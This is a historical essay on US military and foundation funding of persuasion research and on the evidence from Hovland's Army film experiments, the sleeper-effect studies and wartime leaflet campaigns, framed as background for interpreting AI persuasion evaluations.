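# What the history of military-funded persuasion science suggests for AI persuasion evaluations

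## How persuasion is measured, and how military money entered the field

Persuasion research studies how messages, from election leaflets and advertising to wartime broadcasts, change what people know, think, intend and do. In the United States it grew into an academic discipline in the 1940s and early 1950s, mostly under the name "communication research", when military, intelligence and propaganda agencies were among its largest customers. Some of the researchers they paid ran careful tests and found small effects, while others sold methods on promises that their evidence did not support. Companies that build AI systems now run similar experiments to learn whether their models can change people's minds, and governments and universities run larger ones. The older record helps in interpreting the new results because the same problems recur. Effects tend to shrink outside the study that measured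 them, and the people who pay for, grade and publish the work influence what the public hears about it.

### Measuring an effect

A persuasion effect is the difference in belief or behaviour between people who received a message and comparable people who did not. Suppose a town will soon vote on a tax for a flood barrier, and a researcher wants to know whether a one-page leaflet wins support for it. She recruits 2,000 residents and tosses a coin for each to decide whether they get the leaflet or, as the control group, a page about the town's history. Everyone then rates the tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The leaflet readers average 54 and the control group 50, so the effect is 4 percentage points (pp). The control group matters because opinions shift for other reasons too. If she had only asked the same people before and after they read the leaflet, a storm in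 the intervening week could have produced the same rise. With two random groups, the storm affects both alike.

Very different patterns can produce the same 4-point average. Every reader may have become slightly more favorable to the tax, or 8 readers in 100 may have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't change. Researchers also use "percentage point" when they count people. If 45 percent of the control group and 48 percent of the leaflet readers say they would vote yes, the effect is 3 pp, or three more yes votes per hundred people.

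To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD in the town is 25 points, the leaflet's effect is 4/25, or 0.16 SD. A study with a seven-point scale, an SD of 1.5 and a difference of 0.24 would also report 0.16 SD. But in a town where residents mostly agree and the SD is only 10, the same 4-point shift would be reported as 0.4 SD, two and a half times as large a figure.

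Chance also produces gaps between groups. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 25, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4 points, in either direction, about once in three thousand tries. With 100 people in each group, it would do so about one time in four, so the researcher could conclude very little from a gap that size.

Persuasion studies measure four main kinds of outcome: knowledge (does the resident now know what the barrier costs?), opinion (does she favour the tax?), stated intention (does she say she will vote for it?) and behaviour (does she vote for it?). Success on one does not imply success on the next. A resident can learn the cost and like the tax less as a result. She can favour the tax but not plan to vote, or plan to vote but stay at home. Each step also depends on things the leaflet does not change, such as her values, her habits, her neighbours' views and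 the trouble of acting. Behaviour is also the hardest outcome to observe, and many studies measure only answers to a questionnaire.

In 1946, researchers at Columbia University found a problem at an even earlier step when they tested *Mr. Biggott*, an anti-prejudice comic strip funded by the American Jewish Committee. Pooley (2023) recounts in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* that a large proportion of the people they questioned misunderstood the strip. Others, often those who were already bigoted, twisted its meaning to protect their own views.

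Even a clean result on the right outcome may not hold outside the study. *Assigned exposure* means that the researcher pays or orders people to attend to the message, so a resident who would have thrown the leaflet away reads it to the end. A *demand effect* is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher wants. Anyone who reads a page of arguments for a barrier and is then asked about it can work out the study's purpose. *Publication bias* is the tendency for large or statistically significant results to be published while small and null ones go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. *External validity* is how far a result holds for people, places and conditions other than those in the study, such as another town or the same town in the last week of a loud campaign against the tax.

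### From the Rockefeller Foundation to the Pentagon

The field's first large patron was the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1936 a radio research project it funded recruited Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian who had run a market research bureau in Vienna. He later moved the project to Columbia, where it became the Bureau of Applied Social Research. After Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the Rockefeller officer John Marshall enlisted Lazarsfeld and a few dozen other social scientists to plan American propaganda, which was too politically sensitive for the Roosevelt administration to do itself. Pooley, relying on the historian Brett Gary, describes the group as a propaganda bureaucracy in waiting. Its members wanted to make propaganda effective, whereas the existing field of "propaganda studies" had partly tried to protect Americans against it. They adopted the label "communication research" instead.

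After Pearl Harbor, federal agencies hired these people in large numbers. The Treasury, the Department of Agriculture, the Army's Research Branch and the Office of War Information all bought work from Lazarsfeld's office. After the war, there were fewer contracts, and the Bureau turned to charities and to companies such as CBS and General Mills. By 1949 it was deep in debt to its own university.

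The agencies returned to the field during the Cold War. *Science of Coercion*, Christopher Simpson's history of the field's ties to psychological warfare between 1945 and 1960, traces much of their dealings with researchers through the Committee on Human Resources, a Defense Department body dating from 1947. The committee oversaw the social science part of the military budget, about $7.5 million in 1949, and approved major projects, but it did not hand out money itself. Its panel on morale and psychological warfare drew its members and paid consultants from the researchers who stood to gain, including Rensis Likert, who ran the survey centre at the University of Michigan; Kingsley Davis, the new director of the Columbia Bureau; and Carl Hovland of Yale, whose best-known book was based on the Army's wartime records.

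The agencies funded this research partly because propaganda looked cheap compared with armies. Many social scientists also sincerely regarded propaganda as a humane alternative to war. Contractors encouraged the hope that measurement would turn persuasion into engineering. At a 1951 conference Leo Lowenthal, research director of the government broadcaster Voice of America, looked forward with some whimsy to a "push-button millennium", in which an officer would name the audience and the effect he wanted and a researcher would solve the equation. The agencies also had little competition as funders. According to *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research*, from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Washington saw research support largely in Cold War terms, and the social sciences had little public support of their own.

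### Simpson's thesis and his figures

Simpson argues that this money not only paid for individual studies but also helped decide who led the new discipline and which idea of communication prospered. The agencies wanted to treat communication as transmission, in which a sender selects a target group and influences it with a well-built message. Scholars who asked how people talk with one another, or who owns the channels of communication, had no comparable funder. Simpson doubts that the field could have emerged in anything like its present form without military, intelligence and propaganda funding.

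His most striking number concerns 1952, the first year with cumulative data. The military supplied over 96 percent of all reported federal funding for social science. Counting civilian agencies with security missions, the national security total was $12.27 million, against $280,000 from ordinary civilian agencies. For the research centres he relies heavily on Jean Converse's history of American survey research:

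| Centre | Period | Share | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey Research Center, Michigan | 1947 | 99% of revenue | Federal contracts |
| Survey Research Center, Michigan | First five years | Well over 50% of revenue | Federal contracts |
| National Opinion Research Center | War years | About 90% of work | Office of War Information |
| Bureau of Applied Social Research, Columbia | 1941–46 | About 50% of budget | Commercial and nonprofit clients |
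| Bureau of Applied Social Research, Columbia | 1950–51 | About 75% of budget | Military and propaganda agencies |

These figures are weaker than Simpson's claim in his opening chapter that government money made up more than 75 percent of the budgets of Columbia's Bureau and similar centres at Princeton and MIT "for years". His chapter on funding supports roughly 75 percent at Columbia for a single year, though he adds that the true share may have been higher because some private contracts passed on Air Force or CIA money. The Michigan figure covers all federal money, including non-military money. The centre's early clients included the Federal Reserve Board, which wanted surveys of Americans' economic attitudes.

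The 96 percent figure also needs care. It covers only federal money, so it leaves out funding from foundations, companies and universities. The category is also broad. The National Science Foundation's *Survey of Federal Obligations for Scientific Research and Development at Nonprofit Institutions* (1952) includes economics, education, history and logistics in "social sciences", and an armed service can spend a great deal on logistics without spending anything on persuasion. The totals also differ. Simpson's two sums come to $12.55 million. The Foundation's preliminary survey lists $16.6 million for nonprofit institutions alone, while a summary of the final version, in Physics Today's *Federal Funds for Science* (1953), gives the social sciences 3 percent of $338 million, or about $10 million. The compilers probably counted different things. These problems don't make it likely that civilian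 agencies were the main federal funders in 1952, but the 96 percent figure should not be treated as exact to the percentage point.

The military also dominated federal funding in other fields. According to Physics Today, 53 percent of the federal research money that reached nonprofit institutions in 1951–52 came from the Defense Department and 36 percent from the Atomic Energy Commission. Social science stands out more for how much of its government money went to applied research, about 90 percent in the National Science Foundation's preliminary figures, against about half for the sciences as a whole. This applied share fits Simpson's description of a field producing research to order better than the 96 percent figure does. Social science also became less dependent on security agencies. By 1959, Simpson counts $13.9 million from them and $41.4 million from civilian agencies, though he warns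 that a large aeronautics budget may conceal more security work.

Glander, in *Origins of Mass Communications Research During the American Cold War*, also traces the field's purposes to forces of the Cold War years. Other historians start earlier. Schmidt (2006), in *Radio Reception and Theories of Society*, dates both the rise and the fall of communications research to 1936–1943, before the Cold War contracts existed. By those dates, Rockefeller has a better claim than the Pentagon to have founded the field. The chronology is sound, but it weakens Simpson's argument less than it might, because by 1939 Rockefeller was itself preparing for a propaganda war. The foundations also had ties to the military afterwards. The president of the Carnegie Corporation chaired the Defense Department's panel on morale, and Simpson reports that the Rockefeller organisation appears to have served as cover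 for at least $1 million of CIA money that went to Hadley Cantril's institute at Princeton.

Commercial clients are a more serious rival explanation, and Simpson acknowledges them. Lazarsfeld and his Columbia colleague Robert Merton both described commercial projects as crucial to the field's development. A field can evidently learn to avoid questions that are sensitive for its funders without military involvement. Pooley (2021) describes how, in 1930s radio research, access to the industry's data and the hope of future funding led researchers and even noncommercial patrons to treat some questions as too incendiary to ask, including questions about the commercial basis of radio.

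### Topics, people and findings

Sponsors demonstrably chose the subjects of research. The Columbia Bureau studied educational radio for Rockefeller, morale for the war agencies, prejudice for the American Jewish Committee and Middle Eastern audiences for the Voice of America. Sponsors also affected who stayed in the field. Angus Campbell, later the director at Michigan, thought his centre would probably not have survived losing its federal contracts. The men who ran such centres went on to advise the government about research like their own.

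Funders seem to have had less influence on the findings. Simpson concedes that the state usually did not decide what scientists could say, and Pooley shows that the Columbia Bureau's central result stayed much the same as its patrons changed. From the late 1930s to the early 1950s, Lazarsfeld told all of them that mass media alone rarely change minds, and that campaigns work better when supported by face-to-face contact. This must have disappointed some of them. Marshall had hoped to show the radio networks that educational programmes had a large, neglected audience, but Lazarsfeld reported that the listeners were mostly people who were already educated, while the intended audience chose lighter programmes. An experiment with assigned exposure would have missed this, since everyone in it would have listened. When the American Jewish Committee paid for a test of another comic, *There Are No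 Master Races*, interviews with 350 readers found no improvement in attitudes and, in some cases, firmer prejudice.

This is good evidence that clients did not buy the researchers' conclusions, at least at one centre, but weaker evidence that the researchers had no stake in them. If campaigns fail or backfire without prior audience research, campaigners need to hire audience researchers. Lazarsfeld drew this lesson for war propagandists in 1943, and again in 1946 when he called for a full research programme to support broadcasting on behalf of the United Nations.

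Sponsors had more control over what outsiders could read. The Bureau gave the Voice of America a confidential report on its Middle Eastern interviews, and its researchers published unclassified articles from some of the same data. Daniel Lerner's *The Passing of Traditional Society* (1958), the best-known book to come out of the project, did not disclose the study's origin or funder, so its readers could not tell whose question Lerner had set out to answer.

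How much military money changed the discipline as a whole remains a matter of judgement, because there is no version of American communication research that developed without the contracts to compare it with. Simpson describes other pressures on critical scholars in the same years, including FBI investigations and professional ostracism, and he accepts that the surviving records are too thin to show exactly how much influence each pressure had.

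Pooley comes close to Simpson's view on one point, though through a different argument. He suggests that a researcher who cares little about the topic may leave the sponsor more room to choose it. Lazarsfeld cared about method and how people make decisions, and he took on his clients' question, whether a message changes minds in the short run, because it was a convenient way to pursue those interests. The journalism schools that later housed the discipline inherited that question as their own.

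## The US Army's film experiments, 1942–1945

Most American recruits in early 1942 knew that Japan had bombed Pearl Harbor and that Germany had overrun its neighbours, but little else about the war. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make films explaining it. Capra had never made a documentary, but he soon delivered seven, each about 50 minutes long, under the title *Why We Fight*. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) describes two assumptions behind the films, that they would teach recruits the facts and that the facts would then change recruits' opinions in ways that made them more willing to serve and accept sacrifices. A directive from Marshall's office listed six aims, including belief in the cause, confidence in the Allies and resentment of the enemy.

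The Army gave Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist known for his experiments on learning, the job of finding out whether its films worked. From 1942 to 1945, he led the Experimental Section of the Army's Research Branch and guided the work of about fifteen researchers (Shepard, 1998, *Carl Iver Hovland*). Two of them, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, later wrote up the main results with him in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949). They found that the Army's most expensive attempt at persuasion succeeded at teaching but failed to motivate.

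Several things probably allowed them to report this. Although the section belonged to the Information and Education Division, which used the films, its members had not made them. Their main mission was to evaluate the division's programmes, so they had still done their job if a film failed. They also made their careers mostly in universities. Hovland became a full professor and head of his department at Yale in 1945.

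The book came out after the war, when the Army no longer needed the films to prepare men for it. A committee of the Social Science Research Council sponsored the book with money from the Carnegie Corporation, and the War Department released the data while disclaiming responsibility for the conclusions. Frederick Osborn, the general who had directed the division, chaired the committee. Hovland and colleagues published only the studies they thought of general interest and left most of the others in Washington, as summary reports and punch cards for "qualified investigators".

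### What *The Battle of Britain* changed

The section tested four of the seven films and described its test of *The Battle of Britain* in particular detail. The film told how the Royal Air Force held off the Luftwaffe in 1940 and gave the United States time to prepare. Its main purpose, among the six aims, was to build confidence in the British.

The researchers selected whole companies because picking out individual soldiers would have been impractical in a training camp. They paired companies that were alike in age, region of birth and scores on Army tests, so that the men who saw the film would resemble the men who did not. At one camp, 2,100 soldiers filled in a questionnaire before the showing and another a week after it, and half of them saw the film. The team did the same with 900 men at a second camp. Another 1,200 answered only the later questionnaire, in case answering the first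 one had made the men think about Britain.

To limit demand effects, the team presented the questionnaire as a general survey of how soldiers felt about the war and padded it with unrelated questions. To explain why the men had to answer twice, they printed "REVISED" in large type on the second version and said the earlier results had led to changes. The men filled in the questionnaires by platoon, about fifty at a time, in mess halls with no officers present. Nobody signed his name, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by handwriting and by personal details such as age and schooling.

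Lowery and De Fleur give these results for individual questions:

| Answer | Type | Control group | Saw the film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Germans failed to bomb British planes on the ground because the British scattered them around the airfields | Fact | 21% | 78% | 57 pp |
| The Nazis did not conquer Britain because of determined British resistance | Interpretation | 48% | 70% | 22 pp |
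| The heavy bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | Interpretation | 43% | 58% | 15 pp |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | Motivation | 38% | 41% | 3 pp |
| Unconditional surrender is important | Motivation | 60% | 62% | 2 pp |

General attitudes towards the British hardly changed either. The gap was 7 percentage points on whether Britain was doing all it could to win the war, and 2 or 3 points on several similar questions. The gaps on questions about resentment of the enemy were 1 to 4 points.

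Lowery and De Fleur treat a gap of 6 percentage points as statistically significant. In the larger camp, with about 1,050 men on each side, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time if soldiers' answers were independent. But men in the same company shared officers, rumours and newspapers, so the real threshold was somewhat higher. The single 7-point result on Britain's war effort is therefore weak evidence of a change, while the 57-point gain in knowledge is far too large for this to matter.

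The other films produced almost the same pattern, even when the researchers showed two of them two days apart and measured the combined effect. The soldiers' opinion of the films does not explain the failure, because fewer than one in ten gave any of them a bad review. Of those who saw *The Battle of Britain*, 65 percent thought it gave a true picture and another 33 percent thought it essentially true but one-sided at times. In a space for comments, 27 percent wrote that its purpose was something like raising morale, but these soldiers still tended to like it.

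Hovland's team considered several explanations. Newspapers and newsreels might already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, leaving the film little to add. This is plausible for unconditional surrender, which 60 percent of the control group already supported. It is less convincing for overseas service, which 62 percent of the control group had not chosen, leaving plenty of room for change. Willingness to fight also depends on things a 50-minute film does not change, such as a man's family and his fear of death. The team could not determine which explanation was right.

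The conditions favoured persuasion, because soldiers were assigned to watch the film, and it had a famous director and a sympathetic story. The study is therefore strong evidence that one well-made film can teach facts without changing motivation, at least over a week. It is weaker evidence about the combined effect of years of films, posters, drill and news, because the control group had all of those too.

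### One side or both

In early 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected a quick end to the war once Germany fell. Its information staff had often argued about whether a persuasive programme should mention the other side's case. Mentioning it might raise doubts, but omitting it might annoy listeners who already had the counterarguments in mind. Hovland's section had two radio talks made to test this. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the chapter in which the team reported the result.

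Both talks concluded that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided talk ran for 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles and the size of its army. The two-sided talk contained the same material, plus four minutes on American advantages such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. It argued that the war would be long despite these advantages.

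In the first week of April the team surveyed eight companies. The next week, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided talk, another heard the two-sided talk and a third heard neither. The men answered again straight away, on a form that supposedly asked what they thought of the programme. Each talk group had 214 soldiers who were present both times, and the control group had 197.

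The two talks worked equally well on average. The share of men expecting more than a year and a half of further war rose from 37 to 59 percent after the one-sided talk and from 38 to 59 percent after the two-sided one, while it fell from 36 to 34 percent in the control group. The forecast the men were moving towards turned out to be wrong, as Japan surrendered about three months after Germany.

Differences appeared when the researchers divided the men by their first estimate and by schooling. For each group they took the percentage who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who shortened it, and then subtracted the same figure for the control group:

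| Group of soldiers | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| First expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| First expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Did not finish high school | 46% | 31% |
| Finished high school | 35% | 49% |

From these figures the team concluded that two-sided arguments work better on opponents and on educated people, and one-sided arguments on people who already agree and on the less educated. Splitting the results by both education and initial opinion undercuts the conclusion about people who already agree. Among men who already expected a long war, the one-sided talk did better only with those who had not finished high school, by 64 percent to minus 3 percent. Among the high-school graduates, the two-sided talk did better, by 54 percent to 39 percent.

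That 67-point gap is enormous, but it is based on few men. Only about one soldier in four first expected a long war, and about half the sample had not finished high school, which suggests that this subgroup had roughly 30 men per talk. The team warned that the subgroups were small, but calculated that so large a gap would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. In that calculation, they treated the men as independent, although the men had listened in platoons, and did not adjust for the number of subgroups examined. The team decided against repeating the experiment at another camp because the news from the Pacific was changing too fast.

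Less than a week before the talks, the Soviet Union announced that it would not renew its pact with Japan, but neither talk mentioned possible Soviet help. The omission did more harm to the talk that claimed to weigh both sides. Among its listeners, 23 percent wrote in that Russia was missing, compared with 13 percent for the one-sided talk. Among men who had expected a short war, the two-sided talk had a 16-point advantage with those who were not counting heavily on Soviet help, but only a 7-point advantage with those who were. The team inferred that a speaker who promises the whole picture must include every important objection the audience knows.

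### A sample of messages

War Department agencies kept asking Hovland's section which medium worked best. In one test, 253 men watched a film on map reading, 253 saw a cheaper film strip of still pictures with a lecture, and a control group of 253 saw neither. The film group averaged 46.6 percent on a quiz, the film-strip group 48.2 percent and the control group 39.5 percent.

The test compared one film with one film strip, so it can't show that film strips in general teach map reading as well as films do. The film may have had a poor script, or the lecturer may have been unusually clear. Testing ten thousand more soldiers would have measured the gap between those two products more exactly, but it wouldn't have shown whether other films and strips compare in the same way. As the Social Science Research Council explained in its 1949 summary of the book, a fair comparison of two media needs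 a sizable sample of products from each, for the same reason that it needs a sample of people. Without one, the results supply only "hunches" for further study. Researchers face the same difficulty today when they choose tasks for AI tests.

The team preferred experiments that held a message constant and changed one feature, as with the two radio talks. These gave more general answers, and the Social Science Research Council noted that they had often been more useful to the Army than tests meant to be purely practical. But the warning applies to them too. The experiment on one-sided and two-sided arguments used a single pair of talks on one subject, so it is a sample of one as evidence about two-sided arguments in general. The trouble over Russia showed how much the result could depend on what those talks left out.

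### The sleeper effect

The book's most famous finding came from a follow-up study of *The Battle of Britain*. The researchers expected changes of opinion to fade as men forgot the film's facts. They compared men questioned one week after the film with others questioned after nine weeks, each group with its own control group. The nine-week group remembered about half as many facts. But the film's effect was larger after nine weeks than after one on more than half of the 15 opinion questions, and smaller on about a third. The researchers called the increase a "sleeper effect".

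The evidence for the sleeper effect was weaker than the name suggests. If the film's influence on opinion had held steady, chance would have made the measured effect rise on about half of the questions and fall on the other half, which is not far from what happened. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) also pointed out that the claim rested on a subset of the questions, and that Hovland's team had given no rule for predicting which ones would show the effect. There was better evidence for another surprising finding, that many opinions lasted longer than viewers' memory of the facts behind them.

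Hovland's team suggested that some soldiers had at first distrusted the Army's motives and discounted the film, then later remembered what it said but forgot who had said it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this on Yale history students. Each student read four short articles, each attributed to a trusted or distrusted source. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The researchers surveyed the students' opinions before the reading, immediately after it, and again four weeks later, but only 61 of the 223 students attended all three sessions.

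Most students could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember both the message and its source but stop connecting them. The difference in persuasiveness between trusted and distrusted sources shrank over time, and researchers began to treat that shrinkage as the sleeper effect.

This was a weaker standard than the original one. Suppose a leaflet for the flood-barrier tax raises support by 10 points when an engineer signs it and by 5 points when the construction company does. A month later, the engineer's leaflet has an effect of 6 points and the company's still has an effect of 5. The gap has almost closed, but support has not risen in either group over the month. Gillig and Greenwald found that in the laboratory studies after the Army's, the gap had typically closed because the trusted source's effect declined. None of those studies had reported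 a statistically significant rise in the distrusted source's effect.

*Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reported seven experiments, with 656 people in total, that tested whether agreement with a message from a distrusted source rises over time. Participants heard messages on penicillin, medical check-ups and vitamin C. The first experiments attributed the messages to a "nature therapist", and later ones introduced them with a warning that the content might not be factual. Participants gave their opinions immediately and again about two weeks later, and the average barely changed. Together, the experiments had a 95 percent chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale, so a sizeable effect under these conditions was unlikely. Yet about three-quarters of the recent psychology textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves presented the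 sleeper effect as established. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, had come to a similar view after reviewing earlier studies, finding the effect only in restrictive designs that divided people by personality.

*Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect* (1978), by Gruder, Thomas Cook and others, set out the conditions the theory required. The message must be strongly persuasive by itself. Something that discredits it, such as news of a disreputable source, must completely cancel its influence at first. People must then stop connecting the two while the message still has some force. A real increase in persuasion appeared only in the experiments that met all these conditions.

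*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the 17 experiments it took to turn those requirements into a procedure. Some early successes could not be repeated. Results became reliable once participants noted the message's main arguments, learned only afterwards that it was untrustworthy and then immediately rated the source. In a six-week test, persuasion grew when the discrediting information followed the message and declined slightly when it came first. Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the message and the discrediting information affect opinion separately, and that the effect of the discrediting information wears off sooner. Later reviewers who pooled the research also found the delayed increase in persuasion mainly where both had a strong initial impact, and it was larger when the discrediting information came second.

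For example, a resident might read a convincing leaflet, then learn that a construction company paid for it, reject it, and favour the tax a month later anyway. That could happen, but it requires a fairly exact sequence of events. The soldiers' experience was different, because nothing in the Army study discredited the film after they had watched it. The later experiments established a real effect under the old name, but they didn't confirm the Army's original finding.

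### From the Yale laboratory to rules for advertisers

After the war Hovland returned to Yale and set up a research programme on communication and attitude change, which ran for over fifteen years, until his death in 1961. The Rockefeller Foundation, where his wartime colleague Leland DeVinney became director of social science, helped support it. More than thirty researchers took part, including William McGuire, known for his work on "inoculating" people against persuasion. They changed one element at a time and measured its effect on opinion. The elements Shepard lists include the credibility of the source, the order of the arguments, appeals to fear, and whether the speaker states the conclusion or leaves it to the audience.

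Advertisers have to make each of these decisions too, and the findings turned easily into rules of thumb. An advertiser should use a credible spokesman, and should admit a weakness if the customers are educated or sceptical but not if they are already loyal. By 1961 advertising researchers were asking in print whether the sleeper effect applied to their own work. Psychologists also borrowed from commerce. Some of the 1988 experiments used product reviews attributed either to the magazine *Consumer Reports* or to the manufacturer. Hovland advised the telephone company AT&T and helped establish a behavioural research group at its Bell Laboratories, but that group did mostly basic psychology, so his consulting there is poor evidence that he was helping anyone to sell.

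A rule of thumb leaves out the conditions under which the original result held, and people who follow it assume that what held for one message will hold for the next. By the 2020s there were enough experiments to check that assumption. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to present one side or two, use a story or plain argument, and stress gains or losses. The studies had 280,591 participants, according to Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*

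The better option's typical advantage was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 SD when the two groups are the same size. In the town with the flood-barrier vote, where the SD is 25 points, the better kind of leaflet would beat the worse kind by about 5 points. This is an average over many messages, and the option that usually does better often fails to do so in a particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying the circumstances, such as the type of audience, did not make the advantage dependable.

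In an earlier, separate analysis, O'Keefe had pooled the experiments on two-sided messages. Mentioning the other side helped slightly if the message also refuted it, and tended to hurt slightly if the message left it unanswered. The soldiers' reaction to the talk's omission of the Soviet Union fits this fairly well, since the talk could not refute an argument it never raised.

Messages can still have effects, and one leaflet can still be much better than another for reasons that no general category captures, because the review compares only types of message. But it undermines the promise that a designer can pick the best message from a list of rules. *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* requires any such rule to rest on repeated randomised trials that vary the feature in question, effect sizes reported with margins of error, and a pooling method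 that allows the true effect to differ between messages. The 1945 radio experiment meets only part of the first requirement, since it was a randomised trial but the war ended before anyone could repeat it.

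## Propaganda leaflets and Project Revere

Hovland's section could show a film to some American army companies and not to others. Propagandists had no such control over an enemy army, and could often reach it only by dropping leaflets from aircraft. Lowery and De Fleur put American leaflet drops at about three million in the First World War, three billion in the Second and billions more in Korea. The evidence that leaflets worked came mostly from counting surrenders and questioning prisoners. The prisoners belonged to the intended audience, but researchers could not tell from their answers what the leaflets had caused. In the early 1950s the US Air Force paid for controlled drops over American towns, in a programme called Project Revere. Researchers could measure the effects of these drops, but only for tasks much easier than getting a soldier to surrender.

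### What German prisoners remembered

The most admired Allied leaflet of the Second World War was the safe-conduct pass, which promised food, medical care and removal from the danger zone to any German soldier who surrendered. The Allies dropped almost 66 million copies of one version between September 1944 and March 1945, according to Friedman's *The Effectiveness of Psychological Operation Leaflets*. Interviews with prisoners helped to improve the pass. For example, they showed that Germans could not read General Eisenhower's signature, so later printings spelled out his name. Prisoners are less reliable judges of why they surrendered than of whether they can read a signature, and Friedman, who admires the pass, thinks it almost impossible to determine whether a leaflet is effective.

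The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used prisoners' answers to study why German units kept fighting when so many of their men doubted that Germany could win. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), they argued that soldiers were sustained by their "primary group", the men in their company with whom they lived and fought, which gave them comradeship and esteem. They wrote that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). A leaflet that attacked the Nazi leadership therefore did not address most of what kept soldiers fighting.

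Schramm reprints some of their evidence. In September 1944, only 5 percent of 634 prisoners said they were worried about anything beyond personal or family matters, although more than half thought Germany was losing or were unsure of the outcome. Interrogators also asked prisoners which leaflet themes they remembered. In four samples from the following winter, between 59 and 76 percent recalled promises of survival and good treatment, while 12 to 26 percent recalled that Germany's strategic position was hopeless and 4 to 8 percent recalled attacks on its leaders. Each sample had only 60 to 135 men and left out anyone who remembered no theme. The figures also don't show how often the Allies used each theme, so soldiers may have remembered the promises partly because they saw them more often.

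On this account, propaganda had its best chance once the group was breaking up. A soldier who was under heavy fire and had lost touch with his comrades and junior officers thought mainly about staying alive, so a leaflet offering a safe way to surrender became relevant to him. Similarly, trust in Hitler was above 60 percent in most of the monthly prisoner polls from June 1944 to January 1945, and fell to 30 percent only when the army began to disintegrate.

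Later historians have disputed the small role that Shils and Janowitz gave to ideology. Fritz describes Omer Bartov's argument that soldiers carried Nazi beliefs into the war, especially in Russia, and that these beliefs were decisive even during combat. Prisoners of the Americans and British had an obvious reason to play down such beliefs. The high trust in Hitler is also hard to explain if soldiers cared only about their comrades. The dispute matters less for leaflets than for the history of the German army because, under either explanation, soldiers had a strong reason to ignore leaflets.

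### Surrender counts in Korea and the Gulf

In Korea, too, leaflets and military pressure reached the enemy together. *Minds then Hearts*, a study of American psychological warfare there, acknowledges that the effects of that warfare were difficult to evaluate. In *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars* (1996), a study from the research organisation RAND, Hosmer concluded that military pressure produced most surrenders in Korea. Large numbers of soldiers surrendered when the North Korean army collapsed in autumn 1950 and when the Chinese front broke the next spring, and surrenders stopped once effective combat pressure ended.

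Across Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, Hosmer found that intense or skilful propaganda did not necessarily lead to mass surrender. Sustained attack, combined with the food shortages it caused and a well-timed ground assault, consistently did. The Air Force sponsored this research and had an interest in finding that bombing breaks armies. But UN aircraft kept dropping leaflets on Korea until the armistice, so leaflets don't easily explain the timing of the surrenders there.

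Much bolder claims followed the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces produced 29 million leaflets. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an account written for soldiers, says psychological operations persuaded about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert, more than 17,000 men to defect and more than 87,000 to surrender. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* reports that 98 percent of prisoners had seen or held a leaflet and followed its instructions, and that 58 percent had listened to coalition broadcasts and trusted them.

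The 98 percent figure mainly measures how widely the leaflets were distributed, and it would be almost the same if they had no influence. The leaflets urged soldiers to surrender, desert or abandon their equipment, and almost any prisoner had done at least one of these things, whatever his reason. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 soldiers have seen a leaflet and that 300 of the 1,000 surrender. If the leaflets had no influence, about 294 of those 300 would have seen one, which is 98 percent, compared with 100 percent if the leaflets caused every surrender. Distinguishing these cases would also require interviews with soldiers who did not surrender, whom the prisoner surveys left out.

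Even a comparison with the men who fought on would not show how much the leaflets contributed to surrenders, because bombing and hunger acted at the same time. Suppose 40 percent of soldiers surrender in units that received both bombs and leaflets, and 5 percent in units that received neither. The leaflets might account for all of the 35-point gap or none of it. In the Gulf, the effects of bombs and leaflets were especially hard to separate because some leaflets were about the bombing. The Independent quotes one that reminded soldiers of a promise to bomb the 7th Infantry Division and continued, "We kept our promise and bombed them yesterday." Haulman (2003), in *USAF Psychological Operations, 1990-2003*, credits leaflets and broadcasts with persuading troops "in conjunction with air strikes", which is more defensible than giving the messages sole credit.

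Prisoners also depend on their captors for food and safety, so the 58 percent figure for trust in the broadcasts may partly reflect a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think the questioner wants. Prisoners have much more at stake in those answers than laboratory subjects do. Some of the Americans who gathered information from prisoners in the Gulf belonged to a psychological operations battalion that also tested leaflets on the prisoners.

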